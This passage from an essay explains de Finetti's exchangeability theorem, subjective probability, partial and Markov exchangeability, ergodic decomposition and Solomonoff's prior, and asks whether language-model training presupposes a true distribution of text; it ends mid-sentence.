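Suppose the ten coin reports from earlier, seven of which are "heads", begin a series that could continue indefinitely. Someone with exchangeable beliefs and a uniform prior would assign "heads" a probability of 8/12, or about 0.667, on the next report, slightly below the empirical frequency of 0.7. If all ten reports had been "heads", the probability would have been 11/12, compared with an empirical frequency of 1.

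One can get this prediction by starting with a prior and updating it, which multiplies the weight on each $\theta$ by $\theta^7(1-\theta)^3$. One can also skip the prior and simply apply Laplace's rule. Fortini and Petrone recommend thinking in this second way more often. A rule that gives probabilities for the next item after every possible past fixes a joint probability for whole sequences, just as a language model's next-token probabilities do. They give two conditions that together make the joint probability exchangeable:

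- The prediction depends on the past only through how often each item occurred.
- Whatever the past, the joint probability of the next two items stays the same if we swap them.

Laplace's rule meets both conditions. After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the probability of a head and then a tail is $(h+1)(t+1)/((n+2)(n+3))$, and a tail and then a head has the same probability. A rule that gives 0.9 to whichever side is ahead, and 0.5 to each side if they are tied, also depends only on the counts. But it gives HHT a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 and HTH a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.025. No prior over a hidden $\theta$ could produce those predictions, because any such prior would give the two sequences the same probability.

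When a rule meets the conditions, we can find its implied prior by letting it generate data. We draw the next toss from the rule's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat. With Laplace's rule and no starting data, each long run settles at its own frequency of heads, and over many runs these frequencies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every run starts from our ten reports, the frequencies have a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so the long-run frequency is still uncertain under the rule after ten reports.

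### Finite populations

A population of text is finite, and de Finetti's formula can fail for finite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails", and we draw both without replacement. HT and TH each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of i.i.d. draws with probability $\theta$ of heads, the average of $\theta^2$ would have to be zero because HH is impossible, which puts all the weight on $\theta = 0$. But TT is also impossible, so all the weight would have to be on $\theta = 1$ as well, and no mixing measure can do both. The formula fails here because drawing heads first rules out a second head, while in a mixture of i.i.d. draws a first head never makes a second less likely.

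The formula still holds approximately for a small part of a large finite sequence. In *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, Diaconis and Freedman (1980) proved that if an exchangeable sequence has $n$ items, each of one of $c$ kinds, then some mixture of i.i.d. draws gives every event involving the first $k$ items the right probability to within $ck/n$. (They state the bound as $2ck/n$ because they measure the distance between two distributions as twice the largest error.) For ten reports from the pool of 1,000, with two possible outcomes, the error is at most 2 percentage points.

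The bound grows with the size of the alphabet. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and $k = 10$, it falls below 1 only when the sequence has more than 1.28 million tokens. Diaconis and Freedman have another bound for large alphabets, which in the same terms is $k(k-1)/(2n)$ and doesn't depend on $c$. Suppose the 332.2 million documents in Donaghy and colleagues' dataset were all different, and someone regarded them as exchangeable. For 1,000 of them, the error would be at most 0.15 percentage points. For 25,000, the bound is 94 percentage points, which is almost useless.

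A more careful proof would not change this. If we draw 25,000 documents from the collection with replacement, the probability of drawing some document twice is about 61%, while without replacement it is zero. Gavalakis and colleagues explain that when all the items are different, no other mixture of independent draws approximates drawing without replacement better than drawing with replacement does.

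In the finite version, the hidden distribution is the set of frequencies in the full sequence of $n$ items, and the mixing measure in these bounds is the person's own probability distribution over those frequencies. For the coin reports, the hidden distribution is just the share of "heads" in the pool, which is 620 in 1,000 whether or not anyone knows it. If the items are documents and no two are alike, each possible hidden distribution is again a lookup table, which can't handle a document outside the population, and the person is uncertain about which $n$ documents the table contains.

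Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, shows how much the exchangeability and i.i.d. assumptions can differ for finite sequences. If we shuffle seven different documents, the order is exchangeable and each document is certain to appear exactly once. If we make seven i.i.d. draws instead, the probability that each document appears exactly once is at most 7!/7⁷, or 0.6%. Shuffling a fixed list therefore doesn't make it i.i.d. The difference disappears for infinite sequences, where any statistical test that rejects one assumption also rejects the other at the same significance level. Vovk thinks de Finetti's theorem remains relevant to real data if we don't fix the number of observations in advance and are willing to assume exchangeability however many there turn out to be.

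### "Probability does not exist"

De Finetti stated his conclusion in the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*: "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". In the same passage, reprinted in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *Probability Does Not Exist*, he compares objective probability with phlogiston, the cosmic ether, fairies and witches.

Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, explains that de Finetti denied only that probabilities are properties of the world, like masses or temperatures. He thought they were degrees of belief, a view called subjectivism. Costa also distinguishes this view from the idea that probability is a useful fiction. De Finetti thought that people really do have degrees of belief, and that these have to obey the rules of probability to be coherent.

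The usual argument for this involves bets, and the textbook chapter *The subjective theory* gives the full proof. Suppose someone will pay 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if a coin lands heads, and 40 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands tails. Anyone can sell this person both tickets for $1.10 and pay back only a dollar, whichever way the coin lands. The person can avoid a guaranteed loss like this only if the two prices add up to a dollar.

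Coherence doesn't explain why some probabilities look objective. The same chapter mentions a carefully balanced die and the decay of a uranium isotope, whose probability one can calculate from figures in a physics textbook. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who developed subjectivism independently of de Finetti, accepted a second, objective kind of probability for such cases. De Finetti used exchangeability to explain these cases without objective probability. When a statistician says that a coin's unknown chance of heads is probably close to 0.7, de Finetti would say that the statistician has exchangeable beliefs about the tosses, with a mixing measure concentrated near 0.7.

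Fortini and Petrone similarly treat a predictive distribution as a rule for learning from what we have seen, not as the "physical mechanism" that produces the next item. Their example is an urn with an unknown number of white balls. The theorem represents our beliefs as if someone had chosen the urn's contents at random from a prior and then drawn balls with replacement. In reality, the contents were fixed all along and we just didn't know them. Likewise, the prediction of 8/12 for the eleventh coin report describes what ten reports should lead us to expect, given a uniform prior. It estimates a tendency in the people who write the reports only if we also assume they have one.

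De Finetti's theorem doesn't prove that there are no chances. In *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, Herrmann, Levinstein and Mohseni (2025) defend de Finetti's approach and compare chances to latitude and longitude, which help us find places but aren't physical features of the Earth. A commenter objected that a good account of probability in our heads doesn't rule out probability in the world. Herrmann agreed that the theorem doesn't rule this out, and said it shows only that ordinary statistical reasoning doesn't need probability in the world. The objection is right, because a person who believes in chances and a person who doesn't can give the same probability to every sequence of tosses, so the tosses could never settle which of them is correct.

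Commenters also brought up quantum mechanics. The versions proposed by Hugh Everett and David Bohm are deterministic, but GRW theory includes genuinely random events, and Herrmann conceded that anyone who takes GRW seriously shouldn't rule out chances in nature. De Finetti thought the issue made no difference to probabilistic reasoning. If we have to guess the digits in a table of numbers and don't recognize them, it doesn't matter whether they are random or come from the middle of π. That seems right as advice about guessing, but it doesn't settle whether radioactive atoms have chances of decaying.

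We have less reason to believe in chances for text than for atoms. Some theories of physics use chances of decay to make successful predictions. No comparable theory uses a distribution over documents, so the main reason to believe in one would be that our reasoning requires it. De Finetti's theorem removes that reason for anyone whose beliefs are exchangeable.

### Beliefs about chance, without chances

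Schwarz also argues that people who believe in real chances have a problem of their own. He imagines God creating a world by setting a dial for a coin's chance of heads and then separately deciding how each toss lands. Unless the dial is at 0 or 1, any setting is compatible with any sequence of tosses. People who believe in real chances therefore have to explain why a thousand tosses would be evidence about the dial's setting.

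Believers in chance usually answer with the Principal Principle, which says that someone who knows the chance of heads is 0.7 should believe in heads to degree 0.7. But if chances and outcomes are separate facts, it isn't obvious why we should accept this principle. In de Finetti's account it follows automatically, because a belief about the chance is just a pattern in our beliefs about outcomes. *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle* (2025) offers another way to support the principle. It combines exchangeable beliefs with a mathematical theory of random sequences to show how one might derive the principle without assuming it.

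De Finetti's account explains why our beliefs about $\theta$ should follow the observed frequencies, but it doesn't show that future tosses will resemble past ones. Skyrms proves only that people with exchangeable beliefs can't consistently doubt that they will, because such people must be certain that the frequency of heads will converge to a limit and that their predictions will approach that limit. Someone whose beliefs aren't exchangeable could still doubt it.

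Skyrms calls his own version of the idea a pragmatic reduction of chance. On his account, to have a belief about chance is to have exchangeable beliefs about outcomes, and $\mu$ is the belief about the chance. He doesn't define the word "chance" or translate sentences about chance into other terms. Persi Diaconis and Skyrms wrote that if we give up objective chance in this way, "nothing is lost".

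Schwarz thinks this is an exaggeration if we follow de Finetti strictly. Physicists believe that about half of any large sample of radium-227 will decay within a certain time, and they explain this by saying that each atom has a 50% chance of decaying in that time. A strict follower of de Finetti can expect the same decays but can't say that the atoms have a half-life. Schwarz wants to keep such statements without treating chances as basic facts, an approach philosophers call quasi-realism.

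He starts with a person's probabilities for outcomes and extends them to pairs, each consisting of a sequence of outcomes and a value of $\theta$:

$$P^*(x_1, \dots, x_n \text{ and } \theta \in A) = \int_A \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h} \, d\mu(\theta)$$

where $A$ is any range of values. With a uniform prior, for example, the probability that $\theta$ is above 1/2 and the first toss lands heads is $\int_{1/2}^1 \theta\, d\theta$, or 3/8. The original beliefs determine the extended ones completely, but the extended ones can handle sentences that mix chances and outcomes. Saying that a coin favours heads then expresses a belief, just as saying that it landed heads does.

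In this system, people can be wrong about chances, and changing our minds about radium doesn't change its half-life. Schwarz points out that hardly anyone's beliefs about outcomes would support the claim that it does, since we would have to expect the atoms to behave differently whenever we revised our opinions.

### When people disagree

A more serious worry is that two people could have different symmetries in their beliefs and therefore accept different chances. Schwarz imagines one scientist whose textbook gives the half-life of radium-227 as 42 seconds and another whose textbook gives it as 42 years. Surely the second scientist is objectively wrong. *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* quotes an old version of this worry from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who complained that on this kind of view probabilities measure "merely psychological tendencies" and are useless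 for science.

Subjectivists usually reply that people who start with different priors will come to agree as they see more data. The table shows the probability of heads on the next toss for three people with exchangeable beliefs and different priors over $\theta$.

| Prior over $\theta$ | After 7 heads in 10 | After 250 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.667 | 0.250 |
| Uniform from 0.5 to 1 | 0.697 | 0.501 |
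| Half on 0.5, half on 0.7 | 0.639 | 0.500 |

After ten tosses the three are close together. After a thousand, the person with the uniform prior from 0 to 1 has learned the frequency and the other two haven't, because they gave no weight to values below 0.5. Skyrms calls someone like the person in the second row a dogmatist. If the true chance is 1/4, the dogmatist will never learn it, but remains certain of eventually learning the true chance. Everyone whose prior gives some weight to every interval, however small, between 0 and 1 will converge on the observed frequency. So the reply works for people who are open-minded in this sense.

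It also assumes that they agree about the symmetry. Suppose a coin lands HTHTHT and so on for 20 tosses. One person applies Laplace's rule to all the tosses and gives the next one a probability of heads of 1/2, since there have been ten of each. Another applies the rule separately to tosses that come after heads and tosses that come after tails. All nine tosses that came after tails were heads, so this person gives heads a probability of 10/11. If the pattern continues for 1,000 tosses, the first person is still at 1/2 and the second is at 500/501, so more data has driven them further apart. As the pattern continues, the first person's loss stays at about one bit per toss, while the second person's approaches zero.

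Schwarz uses the same alternating sequence to argue that rational beliefs aren't exchangeable. Most people would expect heads next, but they wouldn't if the same ten heads and ten tails had come in a jumbled order. In a blog post, *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025), he suggests that we could set aside some belief for sequences with a clear pattern and treat the rest as exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem would then apply to the rest.

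In *De Finetti's Gambit*, Schwarz adds that symmetrical beliefs are practical because we can't store the alternatives. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences of 50 tosses. To keep a separate probability for each, we would have to store that many numbers and update them all after every toss. With Laplace's rule, we only need to remember the number of heads and the number of tails. Schwarz conjectures that our brains store beliefs about outcomes in roughly this compressed form, and that this is why chances seem so real to us. If so, the symmetry reflects our limited memory and not necessarily anything about the coin.

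As for objectivity, he proposes that there is a correct prior, or a set of them, and that the scientist with the 42-year half-life is irrational because no correct prior would lead to that figure. This answers the worry, but de Finetti's theorem doesn't determine which priors are correct, so objectivity now depends on a standard of rationality that someone still has to supply.

### The i.i.d. assumption as a belief

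Herrmann and colleagues apply de Finetti's idea to machine learning, writing that "you don't need reality to be i.i.d." They suggest taking the assumption that data are i.i.d. as a description of the researchers' beliefs, rather than as a claim that some fixed distribution really produced each item separately. The researchers would give the same probability to the data in any order, and the theorem allows them to proceed as if there were an unknown distribution to learn.

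This helps anyone who wants to use statistical theory without believing in a true distribution of text. A developer can treat documents as exchangeable without supposing that anything generated them at random. But the alternating coin shows that coherent beliefs can still predict badly, so the developer must also consider whether exchangeability suits the data. It doesn't suit the tokens within a document, because their order matters, so people who model text turn to weaker symmetries.

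Exchangeability of documents also says very little about how to predict a new one. The simplest extension of Laplace's rule to $K$ possible documents gives document $j$ a probability of

$$\frac{n_j + 1}{N + K}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of times it has appeared among the $N$ documents so far. This rule is exchangeable and has a perfectly good mixing measure. It also gives every unseen document the same probability, so after reading a trillion words of English it would still consider a page of random characters just as likely as a new page of English. To do better, a predictor needs a prior under which seeing one document makes similar documents more likely. The theorem guarantees that exchangeable beliefs contain some prior, but everything the predictor knows about which documents are similar has to come from the choice of that prior.

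## Is text exchangeable or stationary?

De Finetti's theorem turns beliefs about a sequence into a prior over hidden distributions only if those beliefs don't depend on the order of the items. This is often a reasonable assumption for coin tosses. For text, it depends on whether the items are tokens or whole documents, and on whether the documents are already in a shuffled file or have yet to be written.

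### Twenty words in any order

Nobody who knows English has exchangeable beliefs about the words in a sentence. Exchangeable beliefs would give "the dog bit the man", "the man bit the dog" and "man dog the bit the" the same probability. A sentence of twenty different words has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible orders, and an exchangeable predictor has to give them all the same probability. Even if it were given the twenty words in advance, its log loss on their order would be 61 bits, or about 3.1 bits per word. The model that Donaghy and colleagues trained had a log loss of about 3.7 bits per token on held-out text, which covers both the choice of tokens and their order.

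Some researchers assume exchangeable words anyway. Fortini and Petrone describe topic models, which treat each document as an unordered collection of words and look for topics that many documents share. *Flesch-Kincaid Readability Depends Only on the Topic Distribution in Long Texts* (2026) uses a version in which each document has a hidden mix of topics. The mix determines a distribution, and the document's tokens, including an end-of-sentence token, are i.i.d. draws from it. The Flesch–Kincaid formula uses only average sentence length and average syllables per word, and scrambling the tokens changes neither, so the assumption suits the study of readability but not next-token prediction, which depends on token order.

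### Documents, shuffled and unwritten

Whole documents come closer to being exchangeable. Few people would care whether a recipe or an unrelated court ruling came first in a corpus. But many documents are related. In a chronological list, an article comes before its correction and a message before the reply, whereas exchangeable beliefs give both orders the same probability. Copies of a press release also tend to appear within days of one another. Under exchangeable beliefs, a document can become more likely once it has appeared, as in Laplace's rule, but it must be equally likely at every later position, whether that is tomorrow or in ten years.

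Replies and quotations also fit badly with the hidden distribution $Q$. De Finetti's formula treats documents as independent given $Q$, so reading a question would not raise the probability of its answer for someone who knew $Q$, even though most answers exist only because somebody asked the question. Dębowski (2018), in *Excess entropy in natural language*, suggests that a proper model would treat texts by different authors as parts of a communication network instead of joining them into one arbitrary sequence.

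Developers can remove the original order by shuffling. The pipeline in *ModernELECTRA* (2026) shuffles the files from each source before filling its token budget, to get "a representative sample rather than a chronological prefix". Each file holds many documents, so strictly this makes only the files exchangeable, and only within a source. *Voltic* (2026) leaves the documents in order but splits them using a hash, a function that turns each document's ID into an arbitrary-looking number. The hash sends 98% of documents to training and 0.75% to the final test. Because it ignores the documents' content, the two sets should differ only by chance. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a run that uses neither method. It reads the documents in dataset order and holds out the first 100 million tokens, so how closely the test resembles the training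 text depends on the dataset's order.

Shuffling makes the documents in any collection exchangeable, whatever they contain, but this doesn't extend to documents outside the collection. A random split also doesn't remove copies. If two copies of a page have different IDs, one can end up in the training set and the other in the test set, where a model that has memorized the first will do very well. *Voltic* has a filter that removes documents sharing 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt, but this protects only the benchmarks, not the held-out loss.

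Nobody has shuffled the pages that people will write in 2027 into today's corpora, so treating them as exchangeable with today's pages means judging that the date doesn't matter. That judgement is wrong for text, because the new pages will mention people, products and events that no earlier page mentions.

Suppose the pool of 1,000 coin reports came in over two years, 500 each year, with 350 heads in the first year and 270 in the second. If a developer shuffles the pool and holds out part of it, a constant prediction of 0.62 for heads will have a loss of about 0.958 bits per held-out report. If new reports keep arriving at the second year's rate, the same prediction will have a loss of about 1.015 bits per report, which is worse than always predicting 0.5. The shuffled test was valid for the pool, but it couldn't detect the change because shuffling spread both years evenly over the training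 and test sets.

### A hidden distribution for each year

De Finetti knew that full exchangeability was often too much to ask. In work that Fortini and Petrone quote, he divided trials into types and required exchangeability only within each type, a condition now known as partial exchangeability. One of his examples is a pair of coins that look almost alike. Tosses of one coin are evidence about the other, but weaker evidence than more tosses of the other would be. With $M$ types and an endless supply of each, the representation theorem becomes

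$$P(\text{all the data}) = \int \prod_{j=1}^{M} \prod_{i=1}^{n_j} F_j(x_{i,j}) \, d\pi(F_1, \dots, F_M)$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is the $i$-th item of type $j$. Each type has its own hidden distribution $F_j$, and $\pi$ is a joint prior over all of them. If $\pi$ makes the $F_j$ similar to one another, then data of one type will affect predictions about the rest.

The larger of the two coin websites had 560 heads in 800 reports and the smaller had 60 in 200. Someone who treats all 1,000 reports as exchangeable will predict heads with probability about 0.62 for the next report from either site. Someone who treats the sites as separate types, and applies Laplace's rule to each, will predict about 0.70 for the larger and 0.30 for the smaller. This second person has no direct evidence about a third website, so the prediction for it depends entirely on how $\pi$ links the sites.

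De Finetti also noticed that if the types form a continuum, most predictions concern a new type, and all the information about it is indirect. Fortini and Petrone give a medical example in which hospitals use different doses of a drug and the prior encodes the assumption that similar doses have similar effects. Dates also form a continuum, and a model that learns from pages written up to 2026 and then predicts pages from 2027 relies on a similar assumption about neighbouring years. Partial exchangeability provides a hidden distribution for every year, but the prior has to specify how that distribution changes from one year to the next.

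### Counting what follows what

One natural way to weaken exchangeability within a document is to track which token follows which. Beliefs are Markov exchangeable if they give two sequences the same probability whenever the sequences start with the same item and contain each transition, such as heads followed by tails, equally often. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the current one. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that if the process is certain to keep returning to its starting item, beliefs are Markov exchangeable exactly when they are a mixture of Markov chains. The hidden object is then a table of transition probabilities. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, showed that the result holds approximately for short stretches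 of long finite sequences, if the beliefs are also stationary.

The person who applied Laplace's rule separately to tosses after heads and tosses after tails had beliefs of this kind. If heads and tails are equally likely on the first toss, that person gives HHTHT and HTHHT a probability of 1/48 each, because both start with H and contain each transition the same number of times. HTHTH also has three heads and two tails, but its transitions are different, and its probability is 1/18.

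Applied to words, this symmetry is still much too strong. "The cat saw the dog and the bird" and "the dog and the cat saw the bird" start with the same word and contain exactly the same transitions, so Markov exchangeable beliefs must give them the same probability. We could instead count what follows each run of $k$ tokens, which makes the hidden object a Markov chain with a memory of $k$ tokens. But the symmetry constrains less as $k$ grows. If no run of $k$ tokens occurs twice in a document, then no other document has the same opening and the same transition counts, so Markov exchangeability allows that document any probability. Runs of twenty tokens rarely recur outside duplicate passages, so at $k = 20$ the symmetry doesn't constrain the probabilities of most documents.

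There is also some evidence that no fixed $k$ is enough. Dębowski (2017), in *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?*, ran a compression method on 35 of Shakespeare's plays and on the same characters in random order. The method finds the context length that compresses a text best, and Dębowski counted the distinct strings of that length in the text. For a Markov chain with any fixed memory, this count stays below a fixed limit. For the plays, it kept rising in steps, roughly as a power of the amount of text, and clearly differed from the count for the scrambled version. A few million characters by one author can't show what would happen in an endless text, but the result is evidence against short memories.

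### Opening an endless book at random

Stationarity is a weaker assumption still. Someone with stationary beliefs gives a string the same probability wherever it might occur in the sequence. Single documents don't fit this, since "Dear" is far more likely at the start of a letter than in the middle. A training stream fits better, because the developer joins shuffled documents and cuts the result into windows that can begin anywhere. But this stationarity again comes from the developer's procedure, and lasts only while the mix of sources stays the same. Everything people have written, in the order they wrote it, is not stationary.

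For stationary beliefs, the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem is the ergodic decomposition:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \int F(x_1, \dots, x_n) \, d\nu(F)$$

Here each $F$ is a stationary and ergodic process, meaning that in one endless sequence from $F$, the frequency of every string is certain to settle at its probability under $F$. The mixing measure $\nu$ is unique. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) gives the example of a process that produces zeros forever with probability 1/2 and otherwise produces ones forever. This mixture is stationary, and each digit has a probability of 1/2 of being a one, but the frequency of ones in a sequence is always 0 or 1. So the mixture isn't ergodic, although each of its two components is.

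De Finetti's theorem is the special case in which every component is i.i.d. Other ergodic components can have grammar, plots and cross-references that span thousands of pages, so the decomposition requires much weaker assumptions about text, but we can also conclude much less from it. Al-Najjar and Shmaya (2014), in *Learning the ergodic decomposition*, still proved that as data accumulate, a person with stationary beliefs will come to predict the next item almost as well as someone who knew the true component. This holds in most periods but not necessarily all, because some contexts are too rare to learn about in time.

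### One internet

An observer who sees the process that produces only zeros or only ones give 0000... forever learns which component produced the sequence, but nothing about the other component, including whether its probability was 1/2 or one in a million. Shalizi and Kontorovich explain that in all such mixtures, each infinite sequence carries information about only one component. Dębowski makes the same point in terms of counting. If we estimate probabilities from the frequencies in one infinite sequence from a stationary source, we will almost certainly get an ergodic process, even if the source was a mixture.

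We have only one internet. Even if it were endless and stationary, a complete record of it would reveal only its own ergodic component, not a distribution over the internets that might have existed instead. Anyone who believes in a true distribution of text therefore has to decide whether it is the mixture $P$ or the component $F$. No evidence could determine the weights of $P$, and it is hard to see how they differ from an opinion. (Kalai and Vempala's world distribution is at the level of $P$, but this isn't a problem for them because they use it to represent ignorance.) The evidence would eventually determine $F$, but only for a text that never ends and whose statistics never change.

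Shalizi and Kontorovich recommend learning the component. In their view, a learner should care about the future of the sequence that supplied the training data and not about "inaccessible alternative dynamical systems". This is sensible advice for developers, who want a model to predict more text from this internet and so lose nothing by not learning the mixture.

### Texts that keep describing new facts

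Dębowski has argued for many years that language, if we treat it as a stationary process, is not ergodic. In his 2017 paper he imagines picking a random book from a library. A book that often uses "bijection" is probably about mathematics, and one that often uses "fossil" is probably about palaeontology. If each book went on forever and kept to its topic, the frequencies of these words would settle at different values for books on different topics. In an ergodic process, they would settle at the same values for every book.

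Two topics would be enough for this. Dębowski thinks texts have many more, and he defines a stationary process as strongly nonergodic if describing its topic completely takes infinitely many independent bits $Z_1, Z_2, \dots$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. He calls these bits facts. Readers must be able to recover every fact from a long enough stretch of text, wherever they start reading. Formally, there has to be a fixed function $g$ such that

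$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P\big(g(k;\, X_i, \dots, X_{i+n-1}) = Z_k\big) = 1$$

for every fact $k$ and every starting position $i$. The function represents a competent reader's method of interpretation.

His standard example is the Santa Fe process, which he discovered on a visit to the Santa Fe Institute. Every item in it is a statement of the form

$$X_i = (K_i, Z_{K_i})$$

consisting of the number of a fact and its value. Independent draws decide which fact comes up, and fact $k$ has a probability proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha$ above 1. The text might begin (1, 0), (1, 0), (3, 1), (1, 0), (2, 1). Once (3, 1) has appeared, (3, 0) never will. With $\alpha = 2$, a reader will have met about 13 different facts after 100 statements and about 138 after 10,000, so the supply of new facts never runs out, although they arrive more and more slowly.

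*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) points out that the Santa Fe process is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem therefore applies to it, and the hidden distribution is a complete list of the facts together with their frequencies. These facts need not be truths about the world. *On the Vocabulary of Grammar-Based Codes and the Logical Consistency of Texts* (Dębowski, 2008), which presented the process, notes that they may describe a world that existed before the text, or writers may invent each one when it first comes up and stay consistent afterwards, as novelists do. The statements have the same probabilities on both readings, so one can't tell from the text which is right.

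The argument that real language is strongly nonergodic assumes, among other things, that facts never change and writers never forget them. Dębowski also studied a version in which each fact is a 0 or 1 that occasionally flips. Old statements then gradually lose their value as evidence, and the process becomes ergodic. In *Multiperiodic Processes* (Dębowski, 2023), he concedes that changing facts may be the more realistic model of human communication. So texts can keep describing new facts without language being nonergodic.

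Another assumption is that the topic persists. Real books end, so someone has to combine many of them to make an endless text. As Dębowski acknowledges, whether the collection has a lasting topic depends on how that person chose the books. A general web corpus covers both mathematics and palaeontology, and its keyword frequencies may converge. Even an infinite text could not confirm nonergodicity by itself. If we replace the random bits in the Santa Fe process with one fixed list of bits, the process becomes i.i.d., and a reader of a single text would notice no difference.

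The argument also assumes that language has a probability distribution $P$, which Dębowski himself doubts. He writes that "it seems impossible to point out a correct reference measure" for texts, and for individual texts he replaces entropy with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the text.

### Patterns that no symmetry allows

Schwarz rejected exchangeability because of the alternating coin, and in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* he rejects the weaker symmetries too. He says that without other information, we don't know whether a sequence comes from a steady chance process, a Markov chain or a deterministic rule. A rational person spreads belief over all of these, and the resulting mixture is not exchangeable, Markov exchangeable or stationary.

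His example refutes only exchangeability. He compares twenty alternating tosses with THHTHTHHTTTHHTTHTHHT. The two sequences have the same counts, but they start with different sides, and tails follows heads ten times in the first and six times in the second, so Markov exchangeable beliefs can treat them differently. His point does hold for other patterns. Suppose HHT repeats ten times and the next toss is H. Most people would expect another H, but heads and tails have each followed heads ten times, so the person who applies Laplace's rule to transitions gives that a probability of only 1/2.

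Stationary beliefs can give both of these patterns positive probability, provided they don't favour any starting point in the cycle. But they can't do the same for a coin that lands heads on exactly the prime-numbered tosses. If they gave that endless sequence positive probability, they would have to give at least as much to the same sequence without its first toss, without its first two tosses, and so on. These sequences are all different and there are infinitely many of them, so their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Anyone who gives the prime pattern even a small positive probability therefore has beliefs that aren't stationary, so Schwarz is right about the weaker symmetries too.

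Schwarz's repair sets aside some belief for a finite list of patterned sequences. The remaining beliefs aren't exactly exchangeable, because a few orderings are missing, but this makes no difference, since a mixture of i.i.d. processes normally gives any single endless sequence a probability of zero. Suppose a person gives the alternating sequence a probability of one in a million and uses Laplace's rule for everything else. Laplace's rule gives the twenty alternating tosses a probability of about one in 3.9 million. After seeing them, the person thinks the pattern is about four times as likely as chance and gives heads a probability of 0.90. After the irregular sequence, the probability of heads is still 1/2. Schwarz thinks some belief can also go to Markov chains, and he suspects that the list of patterns doesn't need to be finite if complicated patterns get very little weight.

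This works well for coins, where a sequence usually has either an obvious pattern or none. Text often mixes patterns with chance. A multiplication table is all pattern, but a novel has grammar, a plot and many arbitrary choices. A predictor of text would have to rely mostly on the list of patterns, which de Finetti's theorem doesn't cover.

### A mixture over all programs

A commenter on Schwarz's post mentioned a more radical way out, the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Take every computer program $p$ that outputs probabilities for the next symbol, and let $\ell(p)$ be its length in bits. The mixture is

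$$\xi(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_p 2^{-\ell(p)} \mu_p(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

where $\mu_p$ is the probability that program $p$ gives to the sequence. Short programs get more weight, and if no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture includes the alternating coin, the prime pattern, Markov chains with computable probabilities and processes that change every year, so nobody has to assume a symmetry.

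It also predicts well. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every program $p$ and every sequence,

$$-\log_2 \xi(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le \ell(p) - \log_2 \mu_p(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The mixture's total log loss therefore never exceeds that of a given program by more than the program's length. If a 30-bit program can generate the alternating sequence, the mixture loses at most 30 bits on it in total, however long it continues, whereas Laplace's rule loses about one bit on every toss. But no computer can calculate $\xi$ exactly, because no general method can determine which programs will ever produce an output. Real predictors must use a much smaller class of programs, as Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's randomly generated languages illustrate.

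Beliefs of this kind still have two levels, with a prior over hidden processes, but this now means very little, because Al-Najjar and Shmaya show that any beliefs can take this form, in infinitely many ways. For example, beliefs about a fair coin can have a single hidden process, the fair coin, or one hidden process for every possible endless sequence of tosses, each certain to produce its own sequence. Both versions give the same probability to every finite run of tosses. In the second, knowing the hidden process would mean knowing every future toss, and no number of past tosses makes those easier to predict.

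A symmetry singles out one way to write a belief as a mixture. Exchangeable beliefs are mixtures of i.i.d. processes in exactly one way, and stationary beliefs are mixtures of ergodic processes in exactly one way. Solomonoff's mixture $\xi$ has no such symmetry. One can write it as a mixture of programs that output probabilities or, up to a constant factor, as a mixture of deterministic programs that receive random bits as input. The weights also depend on the programming language. Once someone has chosen a language, $\xi$ gives definite predictions, but they don't single out one hidden distribution as the one the predictor is uncertain about.

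If some computable process generated all text, the predictions of $\xi$ would approach those of that process. But the bound on the loss of $\xi$ holds for every program and every sequence, so predicting a corpus well would not be evidence that such a process exists.

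## Can generalization be explained without a true distribution?

A model trained on one part of a corpus usually predicts the rest almost as well. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, note that developers of large models seldom repeat data, and that training loss is then close to the loss on held-out text. Realists, who believe in a true distribution, argue that the model can't have memorized text it never saw, so it must have learned something stable behind both parts of the corpus, which they think is the true distribution.

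*Which distribution were you sampled from?* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2024) compares this to a nineteenth-century argument. The statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed the "frightening regularity" with which the same crimes recurred, and explained it with an "average man" who represented the whole nation. The crime rates were stable, but nobody now thinks an average man caused them. Similarly, Höltgen and Williamson think we can explain the success of machine learning without a true distribution.

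### Counting the ways to split a pool

The pool of 1,000 coin reports, 620 of which are "heads", can be split into two halves of 500 in about 2.7 × 10²⁹⁹ ways. In more than 99.9% of these splits, the shares of heads in the two halves differ by at most 10 percentage points. This holds for any list of 1,000 reports with 620 heads, however people produced it.

The same counting works if we mark a predictor's mistakes instead of heads. For nearly all splits, a fixed predictor has similar error rates on both halves. But a trained model isn't fixed in advance, because training chooses it for its fit to one of the halves. We therefore need a result that covers every predictor that training might choose. Vladimir Vapnik proved one for i.i.d. data, and Höltgen and Williamson adapted it to a finite pool:

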